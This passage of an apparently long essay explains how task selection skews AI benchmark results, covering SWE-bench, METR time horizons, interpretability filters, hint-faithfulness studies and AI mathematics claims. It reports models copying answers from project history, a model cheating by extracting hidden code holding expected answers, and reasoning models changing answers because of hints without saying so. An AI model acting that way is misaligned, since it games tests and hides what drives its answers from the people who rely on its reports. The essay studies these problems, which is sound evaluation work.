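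Here too, a model can pass a "broken" task. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks and failed 144. If 249 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 105 of them. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed what strict tests required, or already known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that another tester, Artificial Analysis, had dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change history.

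The model's score on the 482 other tasks could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, depending on how many of the broken tasks it passed. So we can't tell whether a published score is too high or too low just from knowing that 30% of the benchmark is broken.

### Only tasks that a program can grade

SWE-bench is also filtered before anyone looks for flaws, because it includes a bug only if a developer fixed it and changed the project's tests. Brand and Denain point out that this favours small, isolated bugs. About 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are fixes that an experienced engineer could make in under an hour, and almost half come from one project, the web framework Django. Human reviewers later removed issues that someone might have solved with more context. Brand and Denain call the remaining tasks a "somewhat biased subset of real-world coding", in which the issue is clear and has a well-defined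 solution.

Models tend to do better on tasks that are easy to grade, partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and a program rewards the attempts that work, so companies can train most easily on tasks that a program can check. A researcher at METR concluded in early 2026 that benchmark builders would have to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do in order to make automatically graded tasks that don't overstate real-world performance at all.

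METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic grading with a fuller review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks came from METR's experiment on developers' productivity and had taken people 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and found that none could have been accepted without changes. The four that had passed needed an estimated 26 minutes more work on average. All 15 had at least three of the five kinds of problem METR looked for, such as missing documentation or too few tests of their own.

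The drop from 38% to zero comes from applying a stricter standard to the same tasks, so it doesn't measure the effect of choosing gradable tasks. METR had picked issues whose original fix came with many good tests, and it warns that such issues may be more clearly scoped than most. If so, even the results of the fuller review could overstate how well AI would do on ordinary software work. On the other hand, both projects have very high standards for documentation and style, and many customers would accept rougher code.

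### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure depends on the same kind of filter. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert needs for tasks that the system should have a 50% chance of completing. METR gives the system a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating success to task length. The tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program scores them. METR describes them as much "cleaner" than paid work.

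To see how much this matters, METR rated its tasks on 16 "messy" features, such as a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. For each extra feature, success was about 8% lower than expected from the task's length. But success rates rose about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, so the filter seems to affect the level of performance more than the trend. However, the tasks were only mildly messy. They had 3.2 of the 16 features on average and none had more than eight, while METR estimates that writing a good research paper has nine to 15.

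Even routine maintenance of the task set can change the results. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or the task was easy to cheat on. GPT-5's time horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time for horizons, based on models since 2023, fell from 165 to 131 days.

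Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error. Chance and a change of testing software explain some of the differences, but METR thinks the new tasks probably also differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it added them without rigid selection criteria. METR took this as a reminder that testers need to define the distribution of tasks they want to measure.

Some of the selection makes AI look less capable. METR's researcher notes that the group mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. METR also calculates task lengths only from people who succeeded. Including failed attempts would make the tasks look longer and raise the models' time horizons. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

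As models came close to solving every task in the set, smaller choices started to matter. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a single modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Three months later, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, such as by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. A tester could count these runs as failures or discard them. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve honestly, discarding those runs removes likely failures and raises the score.

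One remedy is to add tasks that a program can't grade and pay people to judge the results. METR has begun to do this in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one new task, models design evaluations for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of these evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

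In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its general index of AI capabilities. Results like these show that doing very well on gradable tasks doesn't guarantee adequate work on tasks that are hard to grade. They can't be used to estimate a general success rate, because METR and Epoch AI also chose which judgement-heavy tasks to try.

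### A high score with a stated scope

Selecting tasks that can be graded does little harm if the claim is limited to such tasks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each problem had to relate to current research and have a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. GPT-6 Astra, working on its own with web access and programming tools, got 49 of the 50 right.

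The physicists had asked for the hardest problems that met these conditions, and they didn't reject a problem because an AI system could solve it. When an answer was a formula, they added numerical values to turn it into a number, because a program may struggle to recognize that two formulas are equivalent. This kept problems that a rule of "numerical answers only" would have dropped.

The conditions still excluded a lot, including the most important open questions, because contributors left out results they planned to publish soon. Some fields also produce checkable calculations more readily than others. Chandra and colleagues describe the remaining problems as "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to a new case. They point out that a physicist reaches such a calculation only after building a theory, finding a good question about it, and turning that question into something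 calculable. They limit their conclusion to calculations and say that 49 out of 50 doesn't imply excellence at independent research.

The TheoPhysEval team also rechecked several more of Astra's answers that it had initially marked wrong. The specialists found mistakes in their own solutions, and in every such case Astra had been right. Rechecking only apparent failures is much safer here than in SWE-bench, where many different bad patches can pass a weak test, because a wrong calculation rarely produces exactly the number in the answer key. It could happen if the specialist and the model both used the same faulty formula.

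Astra's one failure was a problem whose solution relies on a play on the question's terms. A stricter reviewer might have dropped it as unfair, which would have made the score 49 out of 49. Chandra and colleagues kept it because researchers also have to work with slightly imprecise information. They ran each system only once, and with 50 problems the margin of error runs from about 89% to almost 100%.

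### Telling cleaning from enrichment

Cleaning and enrichment both raise scores, so readers can't tell from a higher score after filtering which one took place. They can tell by making a few checks on the filtering process.

Reviewers who decide whether a task is flawed shouldn't know how AI systems did on it, because knowing that a strong model failed gives them a reason to look for flaws that would excuse it. Hiding individual results isn't enough if the whole batch consists of failed or suspicious tasks, as in both of OpenAI's later audits. The batch should also include ordinary tasks, so that testers can see how often reviewers flag those.

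Reviewers should also examine passes as carefully as failures. They can take a random sample of each and weight the error rates by the number of passes and failures. At a score of 81% there are more than four passes for every failure, so a low error rate among the passes can cancel a high one among the failures. Suppose 10% of the passes and 40% of the failures are grading mistakes. The corrected score is 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.4 = 80.5%, almost the same as before. Reviewers who checked only the failures would have reported 88.6%.

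Scores by difficulty band are useful if tasks are rated before filtering and testers also report how many tasks in each band passed the filter. In SWE-bench Verified, a low share of long tasks passed, which is a warning sign that the scores alone don't show. The ratings should cover the effort of understanding a task as well as solving it. Otherwise, the bands won't show whether the filter favored tasks that are easy to understand, which is the selection that matters most.

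Anyone can use OpenAI's published individual ratings to find the tasks that only one of three reviewers flagged, many of which are probably sound. If models do about as well on those as on similar kept tasks, the strict rule did little besides shrink the sample. If models do much worse on the flagged tasks, either the lone reviewers were right or the filter was removing harder tasks, and someone has to read the tasks to find out which.

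A filter that removes only impossible tasks also raises every score on a leaderboard by the same factor, because no system loses a task it had solved. If some scores double and others rise by a quarter, the filter has removed tasks that some systems could solve.

The software company can test its own cleaning even more simply. It could give a developer who knows the product a small random sample of the fault reports it discarded as too vague to reproduce. If the developer can fix most of the faults after looking at the code, the reports were usable, and customers will keep sending more like them.

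## Screening items by whether a model solves them

The software company could run its system on all 1,000 fault reports and keep only the ones the system fixed, much as the tacrine trial kept only patients who had improved on the drug. This would be useless for measuring a success rate, but researchers who study how models work routinely apply the same screen, usually for a good reason. Benchmark builders tend to do the opposite and keep the questions that models get wrong.

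### Why researchers keep the successes

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. One of their main techniques is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a prompt it answers correctly and records its internal values, called activations. The researcher then changes the prompt so that the model no longer gives that answer, runs the model again with one recorded activation copied in, and checks whether the right answer returns. If it does, that activation probably carried information the model needed.

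Spoiling a prompt and then restoring the right answer only works if the model favored that answer in the first place. If it gave the correct word a probability of 0.1%, spoiling the prompt can't lower that much, and there is nothing to restore. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, say that a model should generally perform a task well before an analysis of how it does so can mean much. That rule can exclude whole tasks. GPT-2 Small, an old and heavily studied model, got 92% on one sentence-completion task in the benchmark and 10% or less on all the others.

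The same reasoning applies to elicitation. Testers need items the model could solve before a change to find out whether the change removes an ability, and items on which the model has room to improve to find out whether it adds one.

### Facts that GPT-2 XL already knew

In the influential paper *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where the language model GPT-2 XL stores facts. They gave the model the openings of factual sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, and kept the prompts for which it named the correct answer before any other capitalized word. They then drew 1,000 of these prompts at random.

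One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Adding noise to the model's representation of the subject ("Space Needle" here) cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Meng and colleagues then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring a state in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. They concluded that components in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

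Meng and colleagues don't say what share of prompts passed their filter. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) report in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that GPT-2 XL answered 1,209 prompts correctly. If Meng and colleagues tried every record in CounterFact, the filter kept about 5.5%. Because it kept only prompts the model answered correctly, the finding is about how GPT-2 XL produces the facts it gets right. It isn't evidence of how many facts the model gets right, and Meng and colleagues didn't use it that way.

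A more serious problem is that a model can answer correctly without having memorized the fact. It might give Sweden as Astrid Lindgren's birthplace because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of the 1,209 correct answers (42%) probably relied on shortcuts like this, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorized. A run-in on a drug has the same weakness, because it keeps some patients who would have improved without treatment.

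Saynova and colleagues built new sets of prompts that separated real recall from shortcuts and guesses, then repeated the tracing. The middle layers mattered for real recall, as Meng and colleagues had found, but late layers at the end of the prompt played a critical role in shortcuts and guesses. The original conclusion therefore held for the facts it was meant to describe, but the filter had also let in many answers that came from shortcuts or guesses.

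A model can also reach correct answers to mathematics problems through invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checked the written reasoning behind a model's correct answers to school mathematics problems. The reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations and for 31.6% on problems with 23 operations. A filter that keeps correct answers is therefore a less reliable test of sound reasoning on longer problems.

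Huang, Zheng and colleagues still used the filter in *PRISM Edit* (2026). They traced 500 facts that change over time, such as who is president of the United States, and included only those that LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct got right. They found that the model retrieves information about the subject in its early layers, almost regardless of the date in the question, and takes the date into account later. Like the 2022 result, this finding describes successful recall and doesn't explain what goes wrong when the model gives an outdated answer.

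### Known under one prompt, unknown under another

Whether a model "knows" a fact can also depend on how the researcher asks. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained small models on facts written as plain statements, then selected the facts that each model got right when the prompt was also a statement. When the prompt was a list, Pythia-1.4B produced 4% of those facts, and Qwen2.5-1.5B produced 60%. Screening Pythia with lists would therefore have excluded almost all of the facts selected for it.

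The same experiments show how to add controls to patching. The researchers patched in the activation for the right fact, the activation for a different fact, and random numbers of the same overall size. If all three restored the answer equally often, the patch would be working merely by disturbing the model, regardless of what the activation contained.

Such controls matter most when the filter keeps borderline cases. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) examined instructions that a model followed with its reasoning mode on but not off, or the other way round. In one class of instructions, 52% of the failures were repaired by at least one patch, and in another class, 31% were. Switching one setting had already changed the outcome in these cases, so their outcomes may be unusually easy to change. The percentages would probably be lower for instructions that the model fails in both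 modes, but patching can't test those because there is no successful run to copy from.

### Scoring only the correct answers

If researchers can measure something on every item, they can calculate how the filter changed their result. Pan and Pan (2026) did this in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* for the common question of whether a reasoning model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer (its "faithfulness").

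Pan and Pan used arithmetic puzzles in which each step depends on earlier ones. A model first answered the original puzzle, then a version with one intermediate value changed. A program computed the new correct answer, and Pan and Pan counted the model as faithful on that puzzle if it gave that answer. Some earlier studies had analyzed only questions that the model originally got right. Because the program could score every puzzle, Pan and Pan could compare that approach with analyzing all the puzzles.

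GLM-5.3 solved 51.5% of 1,000 original puzzles. Its faithfulness score was 50.7% on all the puzzles and 58.1% on the ones it solved, so excluding the unsolved puzzles raised the score by 7.4 points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). These figures imply a score of about 43% on the excluded puzzles. The same filter raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 6.0 points (0.2 to 11.8). For two other models, the increases were 1.6 and 2.4 points, neither clearly different from zero.

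About 43% of GLM-5.3's gap came from the number of steps. Puzzles with fewer steps were more likely to pass the filter, and the model was also more likely to give the new answer on them. Pan and Pan leave the rest unexplained. Part of it may reflect how easy the arithmetic was for the model. The model received the changed puzzle as a separate task, so the score is partly a second arithmetic test, and puzzles it had already solved were probably easier for it the second time. The 7.4 points may therefore not carry over to other measures of faithfulness.

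Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and found several different filters, sometimes within a single paper. One study analyzed only correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but a balanced mix of right and wrong answers on mathematics problems. Results from two such analyses aren't directly comparable, even if the method is otherwise identical. Pan and Pan recommend scoring all the items when possible, and otherwise stating the filter.

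### Whether a model mentions a hint

Sometimes the filter is part of the research question. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note about which answer was correct. They kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

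The filter makes sense because a model that ignored the hint has nothing to disclose. But the 25% is a share of only the cases in which the hint worked, so readers also need the retention rate to work out how often a hint misleads the model without being mentioned in its reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives both figures for a similar experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of several hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Of 29,880 runs with a written hint, 10,276 (34%) passed the filter, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The table gives the results by type of hint, with retention rates calculated from Young's counts.

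| Source of the hinted answer | Hint changed the answer (retention rate) | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 54% | 79.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 47% | 77.7% |
| A professor's opinion | 34% | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 26% | 69.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 11% | 35.5% |

The overall 69.7% is weighted towards the first two types of hint, because they changed the most answers. If each type counted equally, the figure would be 63%.

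Qwen3.5-27B looks much more open about hints than Seed-1.6-Flash only if the retention rate is ignored. Qwen acknowledged the hint in 68.3% of the cases that passed the filter, and Seed in 39.7%, but hints changed Qwen's answer about twice as often (in 44.6% of runs with a hint, against 22.4%). Multiplying each model's retention rate by its share of unacknowledged cases shows that hints misled both models without being acknowledged in roughly 14% of all such runs. Someone who relies on written reasoning to catch bad influences would therefore have about the same trouble with either model.

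A run-in selects patients before the trial assigns their treatment. Here, researchers select questions after the hint has affected the model's answers, so each model and each type of hint leaves a different set of questions. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes a similar point about whether a model mentions a hint, which it calls a "posttreatment variable" because researchers observe it only after the hint has changed the decision. Some of the difference between Chen and colleagues' 25% and 39% may come from the models changing their answers on different questions.

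The filter can also let in changes that the hint didn't cause. Young tried one unwritten hint, moving the target answer to the first position, and only 186 of 5,976 answers changed to the target. If chance produced that many changes in every condition, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the last row of the table. The model would have had nothing to acknowledge in those cases, and excluding them would raise the 35.5% to about 50%. This is a rough guess. Rerunning the questions without a hint would show how often answers change anyway.

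DeepSeek-R1 appeared in both studies and scored 39% in the first and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the newer grading was more generous. Grading certainly affects the result, since a second method gave 82.6% instead of 69.7% on the same 10,276 cases.

Both studies support the claim that reasoning models sometimes change their answer because of a hint and don't mention it. Neither measures how often this happens in ordinary use, where influences are less blatant and often helpful. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

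### A forecasting system that chose its questions

In the studies described so far, researchers selected the items, but in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let their system select which questions to answer. The system searched the news, used versions of GPT-4 to weigh the evidence, and estimated the probability of an event. They compared its forecasts with the combined forecasts of people on five forecasting websites.

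A forecast's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. On all 914 test questions, the crowd did clearly better than the system, averaging 0.149 to the system's 0.179.

Halawi and colleagues had used an earlier set of questions to find where their system did well. It did best relative to the crowd when the crowd was unsure (forecasts between 30% and 70%), when the question had opened recently, and when the search found at least five relevant articles. On test forecasts that met all three conditions, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. These made up 22% of the forecasts and came from 43% of the questions.

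The system therefore beat the crowd on these forecasts, but both did only slightly better than always forecasting 50%. The filter had selected the questions the crowd found hardest, and the system's own score was also much worse on them. Chance could also explain the lead. Halawi and colleagues put it at more than 1.5 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two, and warn that their standard errors are probably too small.

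When the crowd was unsure, the system's lead shrank from the earlier questions, where it scored 0.199 and the crowd 0.246 (lower is better), to the test questions, where the scores were 0.238 and 0.240. Some of the earlier lead was probably luck, as when testers pick the best of several models, so it was important that Halawi and colleagues fixed their rule before testing it on later questions.

Anyone can apply this filter before the outcome is known, which is a big advantage over keeping only successes. A user can see that the crowd's forecast is 45% and that the search found six articles, just as a doctor can test a tumour for HER2 before prescribing trastuzumab. The result supports the narrow but potentially useful claim that the system can add to the crowd's forecast when the crowd is unsure. On forecasts that met all three conditions, the average of the system and the crowd scored 0.237,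 better than either alone.

### Systems that decline to answer

Many AI systems can select their own inputs by declining to answer when their confidence is low. Users often want this, since a system that fixes 400 of 1,000 faults and passes the rest to an engineer may be more useful than one that attempts all 1,000 and breaks things. But a developer can raise accuracy on the answered inputs by setting a higher confidence threshold, without making the system any better at the task.

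The proper way to report such a system is a risk-coverage curve. The tester has the system attempt every item and give a confidence score for each answer, then ranks the items from most to least confident. For each possible cut-off, the curve shows the coverage (the share of items above the cut-off) and the risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). Suppose the company's system produced these results on its 1,000 fault reports:

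| Coverage | Reports answered | Wrong repairs | Risk | Error rate on the reports just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 400 | 80 | 20% | 25% |
| 70% | 700 | 210 | 30% | 43% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 63% |

The company could truthfully advertise 95%, 80% or 60% accuracy. A customer who sees the whole curve can choose a cut-off based on how much harm a bad repair would do. The last column helps with that choice. Raising coverage from 40% to 70% increases the overall risk only from 20% to 30%, but 43% of the repairs on the added reports are wrong.

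The curve also shows how well the system's confidence scores predict which answers are correct. If the scores were random, the risk would be about 40% at every level of coverage. The steeper the curve, the better the system is at telling its good answers from its bad ones. This is a separate skill from solving the items, so two systems with the same 60% success rate can have very different curves. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how many inputs the customer needs answered.

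To draw the curve, testers need grades for the items that the system would have declined, so they have to make it answer everything at least once. If it can't produce an answer at all, they can still report the coverage. Young's models gave no answer that the grading program could read on up to 58 of the 498 questions without hints. Young left these out of the accuracy figures and said so. A model with 58 unreadable answers and 70% accuracy on the rest would score 62% if the unreadable answers counted as wrong. Pan and Pan instead counted missing answers as failures, which made the gaps they found somewhat larger.

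### Keeping the questions that models fail

When models answer most of a benchmark's questions correctly, it no longer separates good models from better ones. The usual remedy is adversarial filtering, which drops the questions that one or more models answer correctly.

Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) used a mild version of this screening in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*. They called a question easy if seven leading open models all answered it correctly with more than 80% confidence. They removed 90% of the easy questions, along with near-duplicates and questions that the models could answer from the options alone. This cut MMLU by 43%, from 14,042 questions to 8,000.

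Scores fell for every model listed. Qwen2-72B, the strongest, dropped from 84.1% to 74.3%, and Gemma-7B, the weakest, from 51.7% to 38.9%. The ranking barely changed, and across the three filtered benchmarks it agreed somewhat better with people's votes on chatbot answers. The smaller set takes less work to run and is at least as good for choosing between models.

The weighted average gives scores of about 97% for Qwen2-72B and 69% for Gemma-7B on the removed questions. So Gemma-7B, a small model, missed almost a third of the questions that were trivial for the panel. Someone who wants to know whether a small model can be trusted with basic questions would learn a lot from the ones the filter removed.

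Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in 2025, admitted a question only if leading models had failed it. Those models' very low scores were therefore partly a result of this rule.

Such a rule can put the screening model at a disadvantage against an equally good model. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and the screening model has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 of them and no chance on the other 800, so its true score is 10%. One screening run removes the roughly 100 questions it solves and leaves 900. Its recorded score on those 900 is zero, although a fresh run would solve about 50 of them, or 5.6%. An equally good model whose 200 solvable questions are unrelated to the first model's would still score about 10% on the remaining questions.

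A leaderboard that used the old model's score from the screening run would show a rise from 0% to 10% even though there had been no progress. Rerunning the old model on the kept questions removes about half of that false gain. The rest remains because the filter removed questions that suited the old model but not those that suited its rival. Models related to the screening model would share some of its disadvantage, as Phang and colleagues found with older language datasets. Gains of a few points soon after such a benchmark appears are therefore weak evidence of progress. A rise of 30 or 40 points is stronger evidence, because luck in the screening is very unlikely to produce it.

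Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the filter keeps the question. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key and the screening model solves 60% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 40% of the sound questions and nearly all the faulty ones, so faulty questions would make up almost 12% of the final set. Builders who screen this way need to check the remaining answers much more carefully than those in an unfiltered set.

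### Testing people with questions that defeat AI

Some tests need tasks that the AI fails in order to measure something else. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) describes a test of how well people work with an AI assistant. If the assistant could do a task alone, a candidate could pass by pasting in the question and submitting the reply, so the test designers keep only tasks that the AI alone does not pass. Selecting tasks this way doesn't bias the result, because the claim is about the candidates and the filter used only the AI's performance.

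The procedure is stricter than checking for a single failed attempt. It runs the AI on a task many times and calculates an upper limit for its chance of success, using the best low-effort strategy a candidate might try, such as a slightly cleverer prompt. The check is repeated whenever the model changes. In trials of the grading, one of 155 simulated candidates who copied the AI's answer reached the passing standard.

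The number of runs matters a lot because a model with a 70% chance of solving a task will fail a single attempt 30% of the time. To be 95% confident that a model's chance of solving a task is below 10%, testers need to see 29 failures in a row. Benchmark builders could apply this rule before describing a question as beyond current models.

### Enriched tests for dangerous capabilities

Some evaluations test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into a computer network. If testers want to know whether the ability exists, they have good reason to enrich the sample with tasks the model is most likely to solve. A random sample might consist mostly of attacks the model can't carry out, and so miss the ability.

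Suppose testers have 200 hacking tasks and choose the 20 that look most feasible. If the model completes two of them, and the testers have checked that it didn't cheat, then it can do some hacking. But the 10% success rate applies only to the 20 chosen tasks. It doesn't measure the rate on all 200, which is probably lower, or the rate for real attackers, who choose their own targets and can try again. A report that presents the 10% as the model's general hacking success rate is therefore misleading.

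If the model fails all 20 tasks, the selection strengthens the evidence of inability, as it strengthened the case against the drugs in CAST. The selection weakens that evidence if the testers took their tasks from a list of earlier models' failures, because a new model could be much more dangerous than the last one on tasks of medium difficulty and still fail everything on the list.

Even on promising tasks, failure shows that a model lacks an ability only if the testers gave it a fair chance. The small models that reproduced 4% or 60% of their facts from a list had learned those facts, and they reproduced them when prompted differently. A tester who had used only lists would have reported that Pythia-1.4B knew almost nothing. A refusal isn't evidence of inability either, since someone else may find a way around it. Including a few tasks in the same format that the model can certainly do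 also helps, because if it fails those too, the test set-up is probably at fault.

The number of attempts also limits what testers can conclude. If a model fails 20 independent attempts at a task, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound). If the true chance were 1%, testers would see 20 failures about four times in five, but an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Testers who report "no capability" should therefore state which tasks they chose and why, how hard they tried to bring the ability out, and how many attempts they made on each task. A developer who later gives the model better tools or a larger budget needs to run the test again.

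## When people choose which tasks are tried or reported

Most of the filters described so far follow a rule that someone could write down, such as dropping the questions that a panel of models answers easily. People also select tasks without a rule. A mathematician gives an AI system a problem that looks solvable, a company announces its successful results, or a programmer keeps a tedious job out of an experiment. These choices are hard to correct for because there is usually no list of what people left out.

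### Announced successes and unannounced failures

AI solutions to open mathematical problems are the best-known case. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains of severe reporting bias in much of the public evidence, where "successes are announced and failures are not". Announcements also often omit the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help, and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

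Human help can be as subtle as the wording of a prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to write prompts that made the problem seem easier than it was.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website listing the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician. AI developers and hobbyists have used that list heavily as an informal test. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

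On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an internal version of its Astra model had produced new results on ten problems. The company put the cost of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who took this to be the cost per problem, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. OpenAI's Noam Brown confirmed that the company had tried and failed to solve other major problems, but he gave no number in the statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

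A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%. Assuming $2,000 per attempt, each solution would have cost $100,000 if OpenAI made 500 attempts and $4,000 if it made 20, and the announcement is compatible with both.

### Results with a known denominator

Some projects count their failures. In early 2026, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, 1 to 2% of the attempts succeeded, mostly on the easier problems.

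Google DeepMind has reported two large runs on the same list. In January its researchers tried 700 conjectures marked as open, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another of its teams reported resolving nine of 353. The 353 were statements that contributors to an open-source library had already written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Some of the statements are parts or variants of a single problem. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine successes concern seven problems, and they count only four of those as unambiguously resolved.

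First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on problems from its contributors' own research. Each batch has ten problems, which the contributors have already solved with short proofs that they have never posted online. In the first round, in February 2026, an OpenAI model tried all ten, and in *first proof submissions* OpenAI judged at least five of the model's proofs likely to be correct. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing their source, and seven of the ten problems got a passing solution from at least one system. That total pools four systems, so any single system may have solved fewer than seven.

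FrontierMath Erdős sets its problems before anyone runs a model. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, looking for the most difficult and interesting. He included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean.

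A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 (3%). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resolved none. In the same run, Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931, but the testers didn't count it because it cost $405, which was over their $300 limit. They had accidentally given Astra too large a budget because OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices.

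When OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in October, it also published the number of problems attempted. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises statistics on attempted problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the total as about 4,000, which makes the success rate about 9%. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI describes only 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which lowers the rate for complete solutions to about 6%.

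| Run | Problems tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős conjectures marked as open | 4 | 0.6% |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 Erdős statements already written in Lean | 9 | 2.5% |
| First Proof, second round | 10 unpublished problems with known short proofs | 7 (four systems pooled) | 70% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 open conjectures chosen for difficulty and interest | 2 | 3% |
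| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems | 372 (some only in part) | 9% |

### How the choice of problems sets the rate

The gap between 70% and 3% can't be due to First Proof having better models, because its second round used models that were publicly available in May, while Astra was still unreleased in August. First Proof's problems were much easier. The contributor of each problem had already found a short proof, so the AI only needed to find an argument of modest length. Most of the FrontierMath Erdős problems have resisted mathematicians for decades, and the shortest proof of any of them could be very long.

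Part of the gap comes from the rule that every proof must be in Lean. An AI system may find a correct argument but run out of money while formalizing it. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) therefore limits its conclusion to what AI can do when it must also formalize the result for $300.

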